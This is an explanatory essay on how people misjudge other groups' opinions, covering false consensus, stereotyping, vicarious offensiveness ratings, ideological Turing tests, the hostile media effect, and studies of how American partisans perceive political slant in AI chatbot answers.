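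Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested whether people rely less on their own answer as they learn about others. They described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked them to estimate how many participants had agreed. Students who would have worn the board gave estimates about 20 points higher than students who would not. The students then imagined meeting one, three, and finally 20 participants, all of whom had agreed. With that much evidence, a person's own choice should change the estimate by less than 5 points, but the gap between the two groups was still 15 points.

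People are slow to learn from any evidence, which makes Dawes's defence less plausible as an account of how they think. Krueger and Clement asked 97 other students to estimate the share of blue chips in an urn where every mix of red and blue was equally likely. After seeing one blue chip, the students should have raised their estimate from 50% to 67%, but three-quarters left it at 50%. If people think that a single chip is no evidence, they are probably not applying Dawes's rule when they rely on a single opinion.

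People also give their own opinion more weight than someone else's when they estimate what a population thinks. In another experiment, students said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and learned how a supposedly random person had answered. The stranger's answer was as good a guide to the population as their own. Yet the students' own answers made a difference of 21 points to their final estimates of how many people would agree, compared with less than 10 for the stranger's.

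Dawes was right that projection can be useful. Krueger and Clement also had students estimate how many Americans would agree with 40 statements from a personality test. The estimates correlated only weakly with the true figures, and the correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for the students' own answers. The students' own answers were therefore their one useful clue, but they relied on them too much. Warning them about this bias beforehand did not reduce it.

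These students were all estimating the views of people broadly like themselves, and Dawes's argument covers only that case. Ruth's opinion is one example of what supporters of stricter gun laws think, so she can infer little from it about supporters of gun rights. People seem to partly respect this limit. In an earlier study that Krueger and Clement describe, participants projected too much onto the general population and onto their own gender, but not onto the other gender. Ruth would therefore project more when a developer asks what "most people" would find offensive than when the developer asks about gun-rights supporters.

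### Exaggerating real differences

Ross and colleagues found that students who refused to wear a sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about the character of people who wore it than about the character of people who also refused. When others choose differently, people look to their character for an explanation. When those others are a group, the explanation that comes to mind is often a stereotype.

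*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) argues that people picture a group by the traits that distinguish it from others, even when most of its members lack those traits. Many people think of Floridians as elderly because people over 65 are more common in Florida than in the rest of the country, though they make up only about 17% of Floridians. People similarly overestimate how many Irish people have red hair, because the true figure, about 10%, is high compared with other nations.

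In their model, a person has the correct figures in memory but recalls them in a distorted way. The distortion depends on how much more common a trait is in the group than in a comparison group. One version gives each possible trait or view this weight:

> weight = share in group × (share in group / share in comparison group)^θ

Each of the person's estimates is a weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The number θ sets how strong the stereotyping is, and when θ is 0 the estimates are correct.

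Suppose 30% of gun-rights supporters reject all background checks, compared with 5% of people who favour stricter laws. Rejection is then six times as common among gun-rights supporters, while accepting at least some checks is 0.74 times as common (70% against 95%). If θ is 1, rejection has a weight of 0.30 × 6 = 1.80 and acceptance 0.70 × 0.74 = 0.52. Ruth would therefore estimate that 1.80/2.32, or 78%, of gun-rights supporters reject all checks. She would mistake a minority for a large majority, an error that rescaling towards 50% could not produce. If 30% of both groups rejected all checks, her estimate would be correct.

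The estimate also depends on which groups a person compares. Bordalo and colleagues showed participants a group of everyday objects beside a second group. When they changed only the second group, participants' estimates for the first shifted towards whatever distinguished it from the new one. Asking Ruth to consider both sides of the gun debate might therefore make her picture of each side more extreme.

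In two surveys of American political opinion, Bordalo and colleagues found that people exaggerated the real differences between Democrats and Republicans, and did so more when a position was more distinctive of one party. Their model only partly fits the results of the experiment in which participants placed 20 tokens along a scale. It can explain why participants underestimated the diversity within each party, since people may forget atypical members. But it also predicts that participants would exaggerate the difference between the parties' averages, and they did not do so significantly.

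The errors are easiest to see in beliefs about who belongs to each party. In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to four groups that people associate with that party.

| Group | True share | Estimate by the party's own supporters | Estimate by the other party's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Among Democrats** | | | |
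| Black | 24% | 39% | 46% |
| Union members | 11% | 37% | 44% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 9% | 25% | 36% |
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6% | 29% | 38% |
| **Among Republicans** | | | |
| Southern | 36% | 40% | 44% |
| Evangelical | 34% | 43% | 44% |
| Aged 65 or over | 21% | 38% | 44% |
| Earning over $250,000 a year | 2% | 33% | 44% |

Democrats gave about the same figure for all four Republican groups, though the true shares range from 2% to 36%. This bunching is typical of rescaling, which must explain some of the error. But rescaling can't easily explain why people underestimate some groups. In a separate experiment, participants thought 19% of Republicans earned less than $50,000 a year, when 41% did. Someone who knew nothing and divided Republicans equally among four income brackets would have said 25%.

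Ahler and Sood also tried paying for accurate answers, making the shares of related groups add up to 100%, and telling participants how common each group was in the whole population. None of these made the estimates much better overall. Projection doesn't explain the errors either. Democrats guessed that 29% of their party was gay, lesbian or bisexual. If they had assumed other Democrats were like themselves, they would have given low estimates, because about 94% of Democrats are not gay, lesbian or bisexual.

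These mistakes about membership affect what people think a party believes. When Ahler and Sood gave partisans the true figures for the other party, the partisans rated its supporters as less extreme. A rater who thinks a third of Republicans are rich could therefore misjudge how they would view an answer on taxes.

Some stereotypes exist without any real difference between groups. In *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 66,214 people in 60 countries. They asked some whether women should be free to work outside the home, and others whether employers should give women priority for leadership jobs. Everyone then guessed how many of 100 men and 100 women in their country would agree. On average, 94% of women and 88% of men supported the freedom to work, a gap of 6 points, but respondents' guesses implied a gap of about 22. In Poland, 35% of women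 favoured giving women this priority in hiring, while the average guess was nearly 70%.

Bursztyn and colleagues found that people perceived a larger difference between men's and women's views in countries where the real difference was larger, as the stereotype model predicts. But the trend across countries implies that people would perceive a difference of about 18 points on the freedom to work even where men and women agreed. The model predicts no error in that case, because there is no real difference to exaggerate. People must also have general ideas about what men and women think, which they apply regardless of the actual views in their country.

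### Rare views and hidden views

Rarity alone may lead people to overestimate a group or a view, perhaps because they notice and remember rare things more easily. Kardosh and Sklar disagree with Gayet and colleagues about whether social knowledge adds to this effect, but both teams accept that people overestimate whatever is scarce. On either account, people would overestimate a view held by 5% of every group, whereas the stereotype model predicts no error because the view does not distinguish one group from another.

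The 60-country survey shows a similar pattern for opinions. Nearly 80% of respondents overestimated opposition to women's freedom to work. Average support was 91%, which left little room to underestimate opposition. But about 70% also overestimated the less popular side on hiring, where average support was 67%. Bursztyn and colleagues call this minority overweighting and represent it as a pull towards 50%. Rescaling produces the same pull, so the survey cannot show whether people overestimated minority views because those views stand out or because people were unsure.

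People can also misjudge a group when they pay close attention but the evidence is misleading. They cannot observe opinions directly, only what others say and do. Suppose that 70 of 100 gun-rights supporters accept some background checks, but only 7 of them say so because the rest fear their friends might think them disloyal. Of the 30 who reject all checks, 15 speak up. Anyone listening hears from 22 people, 15 of whom (68%) reject all checks, and reasonably concludes that most gun-rights supporters do too.

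Gun-rights supporters hear the same 22 people. Each of the 63 who accept background checks but stay silent may think their own view is unusual, which gives them another reason not to speak up. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which people mistake the minority view for the majority view. Supporters would then be poor judges of what their group thinks, though each could still report their own view in private.

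Pluralistic ignorance and false consensus can occur together. Ross and colleagues give the example of infant abuse. All parents might underestimate how common it is, but abusive parents would underestimate it less. Similarly, all gun-rights supporters might underestimate how many of them accept background checks, but those who accept checks would give higher estimates than those who don't.

It is harder to show that silence caused a particular error. Researchers in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Colombia told people how many others supported women working. This changed some of their decisions about employment, so they had evidently been acting on a mistaken belief. But even if no one hid an opinion, they could have been mistaken because attitudes had changed and their impressions were out of date. Bursztyn and colleagues suspect that this happened in some countries, but they have no earlier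 surveys to check.

### What people see of other groups

Few people have a representative set of acquaintances. Partisans tend to know people from their own party, so the opinions they hear from friends make their own views seem common. That would produce false consensus even in someone who gave no special weight to her own opinion. They depend more on news and social media to learn about the other party, and there they are likely to see its most vocal members.

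Ahler and Sood found that people who followed political news most closely made the largest errors about seven of the eight groups in the table. The exception was Republicans with high incomes, perhaps because the media so often mentioned "the 1%". This is better evidence that political news misleads people than More in Common's finding that the politically disengaged were more accurate. Disengaged people could have achieved that accuracy by answering "about half" to everything, but in Ahler and Sood's survey the true shares were all below 40%, so answering that way would have made them less accurate. Still, the study can't rule out that people who already stereotype the parties are drawn to political news.

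Bursztyn and colleagues suggest several ways the media could distort people's beliefs about what others think. Journalists who give both sides equal space can make a small minority look large, especially if they do not report how many people hold each view. Committed minorities may post and demonstrate more than everyone else. People may also infer a group's views from politicians who belong to it, so prominent women who favour hiring preferences could make the policy look more popular among women than it is. These explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

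### Opposite errors in a rating

Several of these causes could produce the same wrong answer, and Bursztyn and Yang warn that most studies cannot distinguish between stereotyping, pluralistic ignorance and wishful thinking. Projection and stereotyping are easier to separate when a rater judges her opponents, because projection moves her estimate towards her own view and stereotyping moves it away.

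Suppose Ruth, who supports stricter gun laws, is rating whether two answers are fair to gun-rights supporters. The first states that most of them would accept a national gun register, which we can suppose is false. The second states that most of them reject all background checks, which is also false. If Ruth projects her own views onto them, she will find the first answer fair and the second insulting. If she stereotypes them as extreme, she will accept the second and mark down the first. She would also mark down an accurate answer because it would make them sound too moderate to her.

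People seem to misjudge opposing groups mostly because they stereotype them. In More in Common's surveys, people in each party underestimated how many of their opponents held moderate positions. Bursztyn and colleagues found that people greatly exaggerated the difference between men's and women's views, and that their own views affected their guesses about the other gender less than their guesses about their own gender. Projection probably matters more when a question is about people in general. Consistent with this, Bursztyn and Yang found that people's own attitudes correlated with the attitudes they perceived in others, though people may also adopt views they think are popular.

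Averaging estimates from people with opposing views can reduce errors from projection more than errors from stereotypes. If Ruth and a gun-rights supporter both estimate what most Americans think about guns, projection pulls their estimates in opposite directions, so the average may be close to the truth. Stereotypes are more widely shared. Democrats and Republicans both overestimated how many Democrats belong to unions and how many Republicans are rich, so the average of their estimates was also too high.

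## Tests of raters asked to predict another group's reactions

Guessing a percentage in a survey is a different task from rating a piece of text. The most direct evidence about raters comes from Weerasooriya and colleagues, who collected vicarious ratings of YouTube comments and checked them against each group's own reactions.

### How the study worked

The comments came from news videos that CNN, Fox News and MSNBC posted between 2014 and 2022. Weerasooriya and colleagues ran nine automated offensive-language detectors on them and chose 1,110 comments on politics in general. Nearly all the detectors flagged a third of these, hardly any flagged another third, and they split on the rest. The researchers then added 600 comments containing the word "gun" and 600 containing "abortion". About 20 people rated each comment.

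The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In a pilot with 117 raters, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. At those rates, a comment with 20 raters would typically have 13 Democrats, enough to decide every majority vote, and two Independents. Anyone who didn't ask the raters about their politics would have missed this imbalance. To correct it, the researchers reserved at least six places on each comment for each group and ran the pilot comments again. The final pool had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents. For each comment, the researchers took each group's majority verdict on whether it was offensive, and did the same with each group's guesses.

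### Outsiders who agree with each other

Most of the general comments offended most people, and about 81% offended a majority of Republicans. Someone who guessed "offensive" every time would therefore have matched the Republican majority on about 81% of the comments. Democrats' actual guesses matched it on 80%, and Independents' on 82%.

Raw percentages like these make guessing look easy. Weerasooriya and colleagues used a measure called Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce:

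> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two sets of verdicts would match if each kept the same number of "offensive" verdicts but had them shuffled at random. For Democrats' guesses and Republicans' verdicts, it is 68%, while actual agreement is 80%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.37, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

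Each comment has three verdicts: the one Republicans gave, the one Democrats expected Republicans to give, and the one Independents expected Republicans to give. Republicans' own verdicts agreed with Democrats' expectations at 0.37 and with Independents' expectations at 0.35. The two groups' expectations agreed more with each other, at 0.49.

If a company employed only Democrats and Independents and asked them what would offend Republicans, the two groups would give the same verdict on 86% of comments. A manager who checked the ratings for consistency would be satisfied, but nobody would find the mistakes because no Republican had rated the comments.

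When outsiders agree about how a group will react, their agreement is evidence that they have similar beliefs about the group, which may be right or wrong. If Democrats and Independents both think that Republicans take offence at any joke about Donald Trump, they will both predict offence at every such joke, including the ones that Republicans find funny.

The groups made different kinds of errors. Independents overestimated how often both parties would be offended. They expected 87% of the comments to offend Republicans and 88% to offend Democrats, but the actual figures were 81% and 82%. Democrats estimated almost exactly how often Republicans would be offended, but misjudged which comments would offend them. They recognised only about half of the comments that a majority of Republicans did not mind.

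### Guesses compared with raters' own reactions

If people understood the other groups at all, their guesses should have matched those groups' verdicts better than their own reactions did. The table gives the kappa for the guesses and for the reactions on the general comments.

| Group being judged | Outsiders | Agreement with outsiders' own reactions | Agreement with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
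| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Asking raters to guess the other group's reactions improved the match by at most 0.04, and in two of the six cases it made the match worse. A developer who wanted to know what offends Republicans would have learned about as much by asking Democrats what they themselves found offensive. The kappas are consistent with raters mostly repeating their own reactions, but also with raters changing many answers and being wrong about as often as they were right.

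The table also casts doubt on Weerasooriya and colleagues' conclusions that Republicans are the worst at predicting others and the least understood. Republicans predicted Democrats about as accurately (0.38) as Democrats predicted Republicans (0.37). Democrats and Independents predicted each other better, but their own reactions were more alike, so they would have scored well without understanding each other any better.

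### Guns and abortion

Republicans and Independents agreed at 0.57 about which comments on abortion would offend Democrats, the highest agreement between any two groups in the study. But their guesses matched the Democrats' own judgments no better than chance, with agreement of −0.05 for Republicans and 0.00 for Independents.

The poor predictions of Democrats' reactions to comments about abortion may mean that nobody understood Democrats on the issue, or that Democrats were so divided that there was little to predict. One comment called abortion murder and asked what was wrong with people who support it. Two-thirds of the Democrats who rated it found it offensive, and Democratic women were evenly split. On a panel of six, a two-thirds majority is four against two, which becomes a tie if one person changes their mind. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing how well Democrats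 agreed with each other on the abortion comments in particular.

The results on gun comments are harder to use. Every comparison between human groups gave a kappa between −0.05 and 0.10. Even the first-person reactions of Democrats and Independents had a kappa of −0.04, compared with 0.43 on general comments. Weerasooriya and colleagues interpret this as considerable disagreement. It could also mean that raters gave nearly every gun comment the same rating, since kappa can then fall to about zero even when people mostly agree, or that something was wrong with the ratings. These figures are too ambiguous to support any claim about how well people understand gun owners.

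### The 2024 reanalysis

Pandita and colleagues reanalyzed the same ratings, looking at individuals as well as majorities. Their measures of cohesion within a group included Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with any number of raters. They used a related statistic for cohesion between raters from different groups. They also measured voting agreement, which compares the most popular answer in one group with the most popular answer in another.

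Independents' guesses about Republicans scored 0.354 on voting agreement, while Democrats' guesses about Republicans scored 0.247. Pandita and colleagues conclude that Independents understand Republicans better than Democrats do, and suggest that projects with limited budgets could use Independents to approximate the views of both parties. They warn that such a panel would probably miss "dog whistles", insults that only the target group notices.

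In the original analysis, Democrats scored slightly higher than Independents, 0.37 to 0.35. The reanalysis may have reversed this because it combined all the topics, whereas the original figures covered only the general comments. On abortion, Independents' guesses about Republicans had a kappa of 0.15, compared with −0.01 for Democrats' guesses. Independents' advantage may therefore depend on the subject, which makes it risky to use them as general stand-ins.

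The figures for individuals are more surprising. They give the agreement between one Republican's own rating and each of the following:

| Compared with a Republican's own rating | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Another Republican's own rating | 0.139 |
| A non-Republican's own rating | 0.154 |
| An Independent's guess about Republicans | 0.163 |
| A Democrat's guess about Republicans | 0.127 |

An Independent's guess predicted what a given Republican would say at least as well as another Republican's opinion did, and a Democrat's guess was only slightly worse. When Pandita and colleagues shuffled the party labels at random, agreement within the resulting groups was typically about 0.16, higher than among real Republicans. Individual taste seems to have mattered much more than party. This weakens the study as a test of whether people understand other groups, because on many comments there was little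 group opinion to understand.

Some of the disagreement may have come from careless raters. Pandita and colleagues used the CrowdTruth tool, which scores raters by how much they agree with others, and removed the 25 of 726 raters who scored below 0.1 (eight Democrats, nine Republicans and eight Independents). Nearly every measure of agreement rose. Independents' score for predicting Republicans rose from 0.354 to 0.393, and Democrats' score for the same task rose from 0.247 to 0.283, so the gap between them barely changed. Republicans' agreement with one another rose from 0.139 to 0.167 but was still the lowest of the three groups.

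Removing people who disagree with others is bound to increase agreement, as Pandita and colleagues acknowledge, but the effect was large in a second dataset, which had only first-person ratings of posts from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Agreement among Republicans started at 0.185, well below the figures for Democrats (0.283) and Independents (0.292). After the researchers removed 12 of the 232 Republicans, it rose to 0.307, the highest of the three. A group can look divided because a few of its members click at random, and a developer who compares groups should check for that first. When raters are guessing about outsiders, though, the same filter also removes anyone who correctly doubts a shared stereotype.

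### How well could anyone have done?

When the members of a group disagree, even someone who understands the group perfectly will often predict its verdict wrongly. Democrats split evenly on one comment that celebrated "liberal tears". Another six Democrats might easily have given a clear majority either way, and no outsider could have known which six would rate it.

It is possible to work out roughly how much this matters. Treat 0.14 as the reliability of a single Republican rater, meaning the correlation one would expect between the ratings of two Republicans picked at random. An average over several raters is more reliable, because some of their individual quirks cancel out. The standard rule for this, the Spearman–Brown formula, is:

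> reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. For six Republicans, the minimum on each comment, the formula gives 0.84 / 1.70, or only about 0.49. This is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels of six Republicans who rate the same comments.

The highest correlation that guesses can be expected to reach with such a panel is the square root of its reliability, about 0.70. Only someone who knew exactly how Republicans as a whole react to every comment would reach it. With 20 Republicans rating each comment, the maximum would rise to about 0.87.

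Outsiders also disagree with one another about what Republicans think, which lowers the ceiling further. The ceiling on the correlation between two panels is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Single-rater agreement was 0.172 for Democrats' guesses about Republicans and 0.188 for Independents' guesses, so panels of six would have reliabilities of about 0.55 and 0.58.

| Comparison | Measured kappa | Approximate ceiling | Share of ceiling |
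|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' guesses and Republicans' verdicts | 0.37 | 0.52 | 71% |
| Independents' guesses and Republicans' verdicts | 0.35 | 0.54 | 65% |
| Democrats' guesses and Independents' guesses | 0.49 | 0.57 | 86% |

This arithmetic is rough, because kappa for yes-or-no verdicts differs from a correlation between averages, and the reliabilities come from all the comments while the kappas come from the general ones. Still, outsiders were better at predicting Republicans than a kappa of 0.35 suggests, since even perfect knowledge would have left them well short of 1. Part of the difference between 0.49 and 0.37 arises because Republicans' own ratings were the noisiest of the three sets. Noise doesn't explain all of it, though, and relative to what was possible, Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with Republicans.

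Even if the outsiders had been right about Republicans, their agreement with one another could not have shown it.

### From YouTube comments to AI answers

Predicting offence is a narrow task. A rater could know every common Republican position on guns and still not know whether a crude joke about gun owners would bother Republicans. Much of the task was about manners. Among the general comments that contained one particular swear word, 94% offended Republicans and 88% offended Democrats, which a rater could guess without any political knowledge.

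Chatbots rarely swear at their users, so a rater who judges a chatbot's answers has fewer easy cases. Raters could therefore be worse at predicting another group's reactions to AI answers than to YouTube comments. But they might do better when judging arguments, if they know other groups' arguments better than those groups' tastes.

The choice of raters also matters. They were American crowd workers, mostly White and mostly between 25 and 34, who earned a flat ten cents per comment. The median rater finished a batch of 30 comments in 23 minutes, which leaves 46 seconds to read each comment, react to it, guess two other groups' reactions and answer further questions. People might guess better with more time or a reward for accuracy. Guesses about Republicans were scored against the reactions of Republicans on Mechanical Turk, so a Democrat who described the average Republican voter correctly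 could have scored badly against six younger Republicans who do small tasks online.

Weerasooriya and colleagues propose using the same method for religious divisions and in other countries. The method is not specific to American parties, but the results may well apply only to them.

### Can people state their opponents' case?

Another way to test whether people understand a group is to have them argue as if they belonged to it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this in 2011 as the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test* defines Caplan's test as one of whether a person can state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their supporters do.

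Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, tested how well people in Britain could imitate their opponents' reasons on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. They asked 600 people, 100 from each side of each topic, for three reasons someone on their own side might give and three an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed with a rater who scored it at least as high as the average score for genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest whole number.

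| Writers | Group they imitated | Group's rating of its own members' reasons | Group's rating of the imitations | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% |
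| Remain voters | Leave voters | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% |

Every group preferred its own members' reasons, but often only slightly. People who said they had read a lot about the topic, or had often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass.

These pass rates are somewhat generous. Many writers included sneers in their imitations, which Brand and colleagues removed before raters saw the text. One writer had described vaccine opponents as idiots who think they will become magnetic, but raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." The pass mark could also be low. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about genuine reasons for not being vegan, so an imitation passed if they neither agreed nor disagreed with it. When Brand and colleagues counted only ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree", the vegans' pass rate fell from 71% to 32%.

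Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an American version, using data from 2019. The researchers asked 902 partisans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because", and assigned half of them to write as members of the party they opposed. Then 746 other partisans tried to tell the real statements from the fakes, with a bonus for correct answers. They did no better than chance, even with statements that claimed to come from their own party. Strong partisans wrote fakes as convincing as those of moderates. A statistical model identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that human readers missed.

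In Mike Yeomans's *The straw man effect* (2022), partisans on both sides of the American health care debate described the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare. They had a limited ability to imitate their opponents, and their imitations were usually less extreme than the real arguments, whereas surveys of perception gaps would suggest the reverse. Participants who knew more about politics described their own side better but not the other side.

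The results may differ because the tasks required different knowledge. Brand and colleagues asked for reasons an opponent "might" give, and the American partisans needed to write only one believable statement, which anyone who follows the news can do by repeating a familiar slogan. Describing the *most common* arguments requires knowing how often people make them, which is closer to the questions survey respondents get wrong. Health care may also be a harder subject, or the computer analysis in Yeomans's study may have picked up differences that people would overlook.

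The test can also serve as an exercise. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 participants at an American university argue for either their own side of an issue or the other side, in writing or in an online debate. Those who debated for the other side still felt warmer towards their opponents about two weeks later. But participants who argued more convincingly did not change more than the rest, so feeling warmer towards a group is a poor sign that someone has learned to represent it.

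Ruth could probably write a paragraph for gun rights that many gun-rights supporters would accept, and she would probably notice if a chatbot left out their best-known argument. She could do both and still believe that most of them reject all background checks, because she can write a passable imitation without estimating how many people hold the view. She can also write one without predicting how they would react to a particular sentence, which is what she would have to do in a vicarious rating.

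## How partisans judge whether an AI answer is slanted

Developers also ask raters which political side an answer favours. The side people name is the answer's perceived slant. Ruth cannot tell from the text alone that an answer on guns leans left. She also needs some idea of where the middle of opinion lies, which is a second-order belief. Her own politics can also affect what she sees. Psychologists studied this with television news long before people rated chatbot answers.

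### One broadcast, two opposite complaints

In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut, shortly after the Israeli army moved into the west of the city. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students the same six segments of American network news, 36 minutes in total, about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Sixty-eight of the students called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. They rated the segments from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair.

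| | Pro-Israeli students | Neutral students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the coverage | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel they considered favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel they considered unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers they expected to become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the news was biased against it. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect.

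Vallone and his colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that partisans tend to accept evidence for their own side at face value and look for flaws in the rest, so they come to believe that most of the good evidence supports them. A report that gives both sides equal weight then looks distorted to them. As Ross told The Washington Post, someone who believes the world is black and someone who believes it is white will both see bias in a report that it is gray. The second is that the two sides seem to have noticed or remembered different things, since they disagreed about how many of the references to Israel were favourable. When the researchers controlled for that disagreement, the sides still differed about how biased the coverage was, so both explanations probably apply.

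The last row of the table shows that partisans on each side expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against their side, a second-order belief much like a vicarious rating. The two estimates cannot both be right, but the study does not show which was closer, because nobody measured whether neutral viewers changed their minds. The neutral students' ratings were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students, but the neutral students who knew most about the conflict rated the coverage about midway between the two sides.

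Among partisans, those who said they knew most about the conflict saw the most bias against their side. They were also the most emotionally involved, so it is hard to tell whether knowledge or emotional involvement mattered more. Either way, a developer who recruits well-informed raters for political topics may be recruiting the people with the strongest reactions.

Partisans do not always see hostile bias. After the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate newspaper and magazine articles, and found no general tendency to see it. Few of these participants still cared about the campaign. Raters are therefore more likely to see hostile bias in answers about abortion than in answers about a dispute they no longer care about.

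People may also learn from friends to expect bias. Eveland and Shah (2003) used a national survey to examine whether talking with like-minded people reinforces Republicans' belief that the news media lean left. People could come to believe that chatbots are biased the same way, before ever using one.

### What the effect predicts for an AI answer

Imagine that Democrats and Republicans score an answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), where 0 is the actual middle of public opinion. The answer really stands at s, and the hostile media effect moves each party's score h points away from its own side:

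> Democrats' score = s + h
>
> Republicans' score = s − h

If h is 3, Democrats rate an answer in the exact middle at +3 (leaning right), and Republicans rate it at −3 (leaning left). If an answer's true position is −5, Democrats rate it at −2 and Republicans at −8. The parties should therefore disagree about which way an answer leans when it is close to the middle, but only about how far it leans when it is far enough from the middle.

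### What Americans saw in the models of early 2025

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested how Americans perceive AI answers in a study that Harrison (2025) describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Some of the questions came from participants. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments, or about 18 each. Participants compared answers in pairs without seeing the models' names.

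Grimmer explains the scoring in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. Participants said whether one answer was more biased than the other, both were biased or neither was, and then gave the direction of any bias. The researchers averaged these judgments into a score for each model, where a negative score meant a slant to the left. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17. Participants thought it leaned left on 27 topics and saw no slant on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scored −0.02. Participants thought it leaned left on six topics, right on three and neither way on 21.

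On 18 of the 30 questions, participants thought nearly all the models leaned left. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the second strongest in those of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which advertises its models as unbiased. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They also saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven.

These results resemble the −2 and −8 in the example, where both parties see a slant towards the same side but Republicans see a stronger one. The hostile media effect predicts this gap. But the gap does not show that Republicans exaggerate, because Democrats might instead be failing to notice a slant in their own favour.

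Answers about the death penalty show what participants were reacting to. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition, saying it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The model did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and participants thought its answer leaned left. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

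Instructing models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, and Polarization Research Lab reports that the change was largest among Republicans. Harrison adds that participants rated the neutral answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the models that wrote them. The answers also contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better coverage of the arguments and how much from a more careful tone, which can hide missing viewpoints.

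### Later models

Hall (2025) reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grimmer and his colleagues repeated the exercise with the major models available by late summer 2025. Participants saw the strongest left slant in xAI's Grok, and Gemini was the only model they did not see as noticeably left-leaning. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party.

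Democrats, Republicans and Independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than answers that favoured their own side. Hall concludes that people do not want a chatbot that echoes their politics. But people may also call an answer unslanted because they like it, just as participants in the study by Stray and colleagues tended to call answers fair when they approved of them. The neutrality prompt is better evidence for Hall's conclusion because the researchers used it to change the answers and then compared people's ratings.

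In June 2026, *The Washington Post* asked newer models the study's questions. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5.5 and reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. A single reporter decided which arguments were left-leaning and which were right-leaning, so these figures do not measure how slanted partisans would find the answers.

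The *Post*'s results also depend heavily on how it asked the questions. Its instructions limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, which leaves little room to present a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test while removing the instructions step by step. It then keeps only the questions on which at least 30% of each party holds the position the test assigned to that party.

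| Conditions | GPT-5.5: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s instructions | about 80% | 38% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Without instructions, on questions that divide the parties | 16% | 0% |

Some slant remained. An answer can give both sides and still favor one. Under a stricter scoring rule, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the questions in the last row showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30% of Claude's. Other AI models scored the answers, though their scores almost always matched the *Post*'s own labels.

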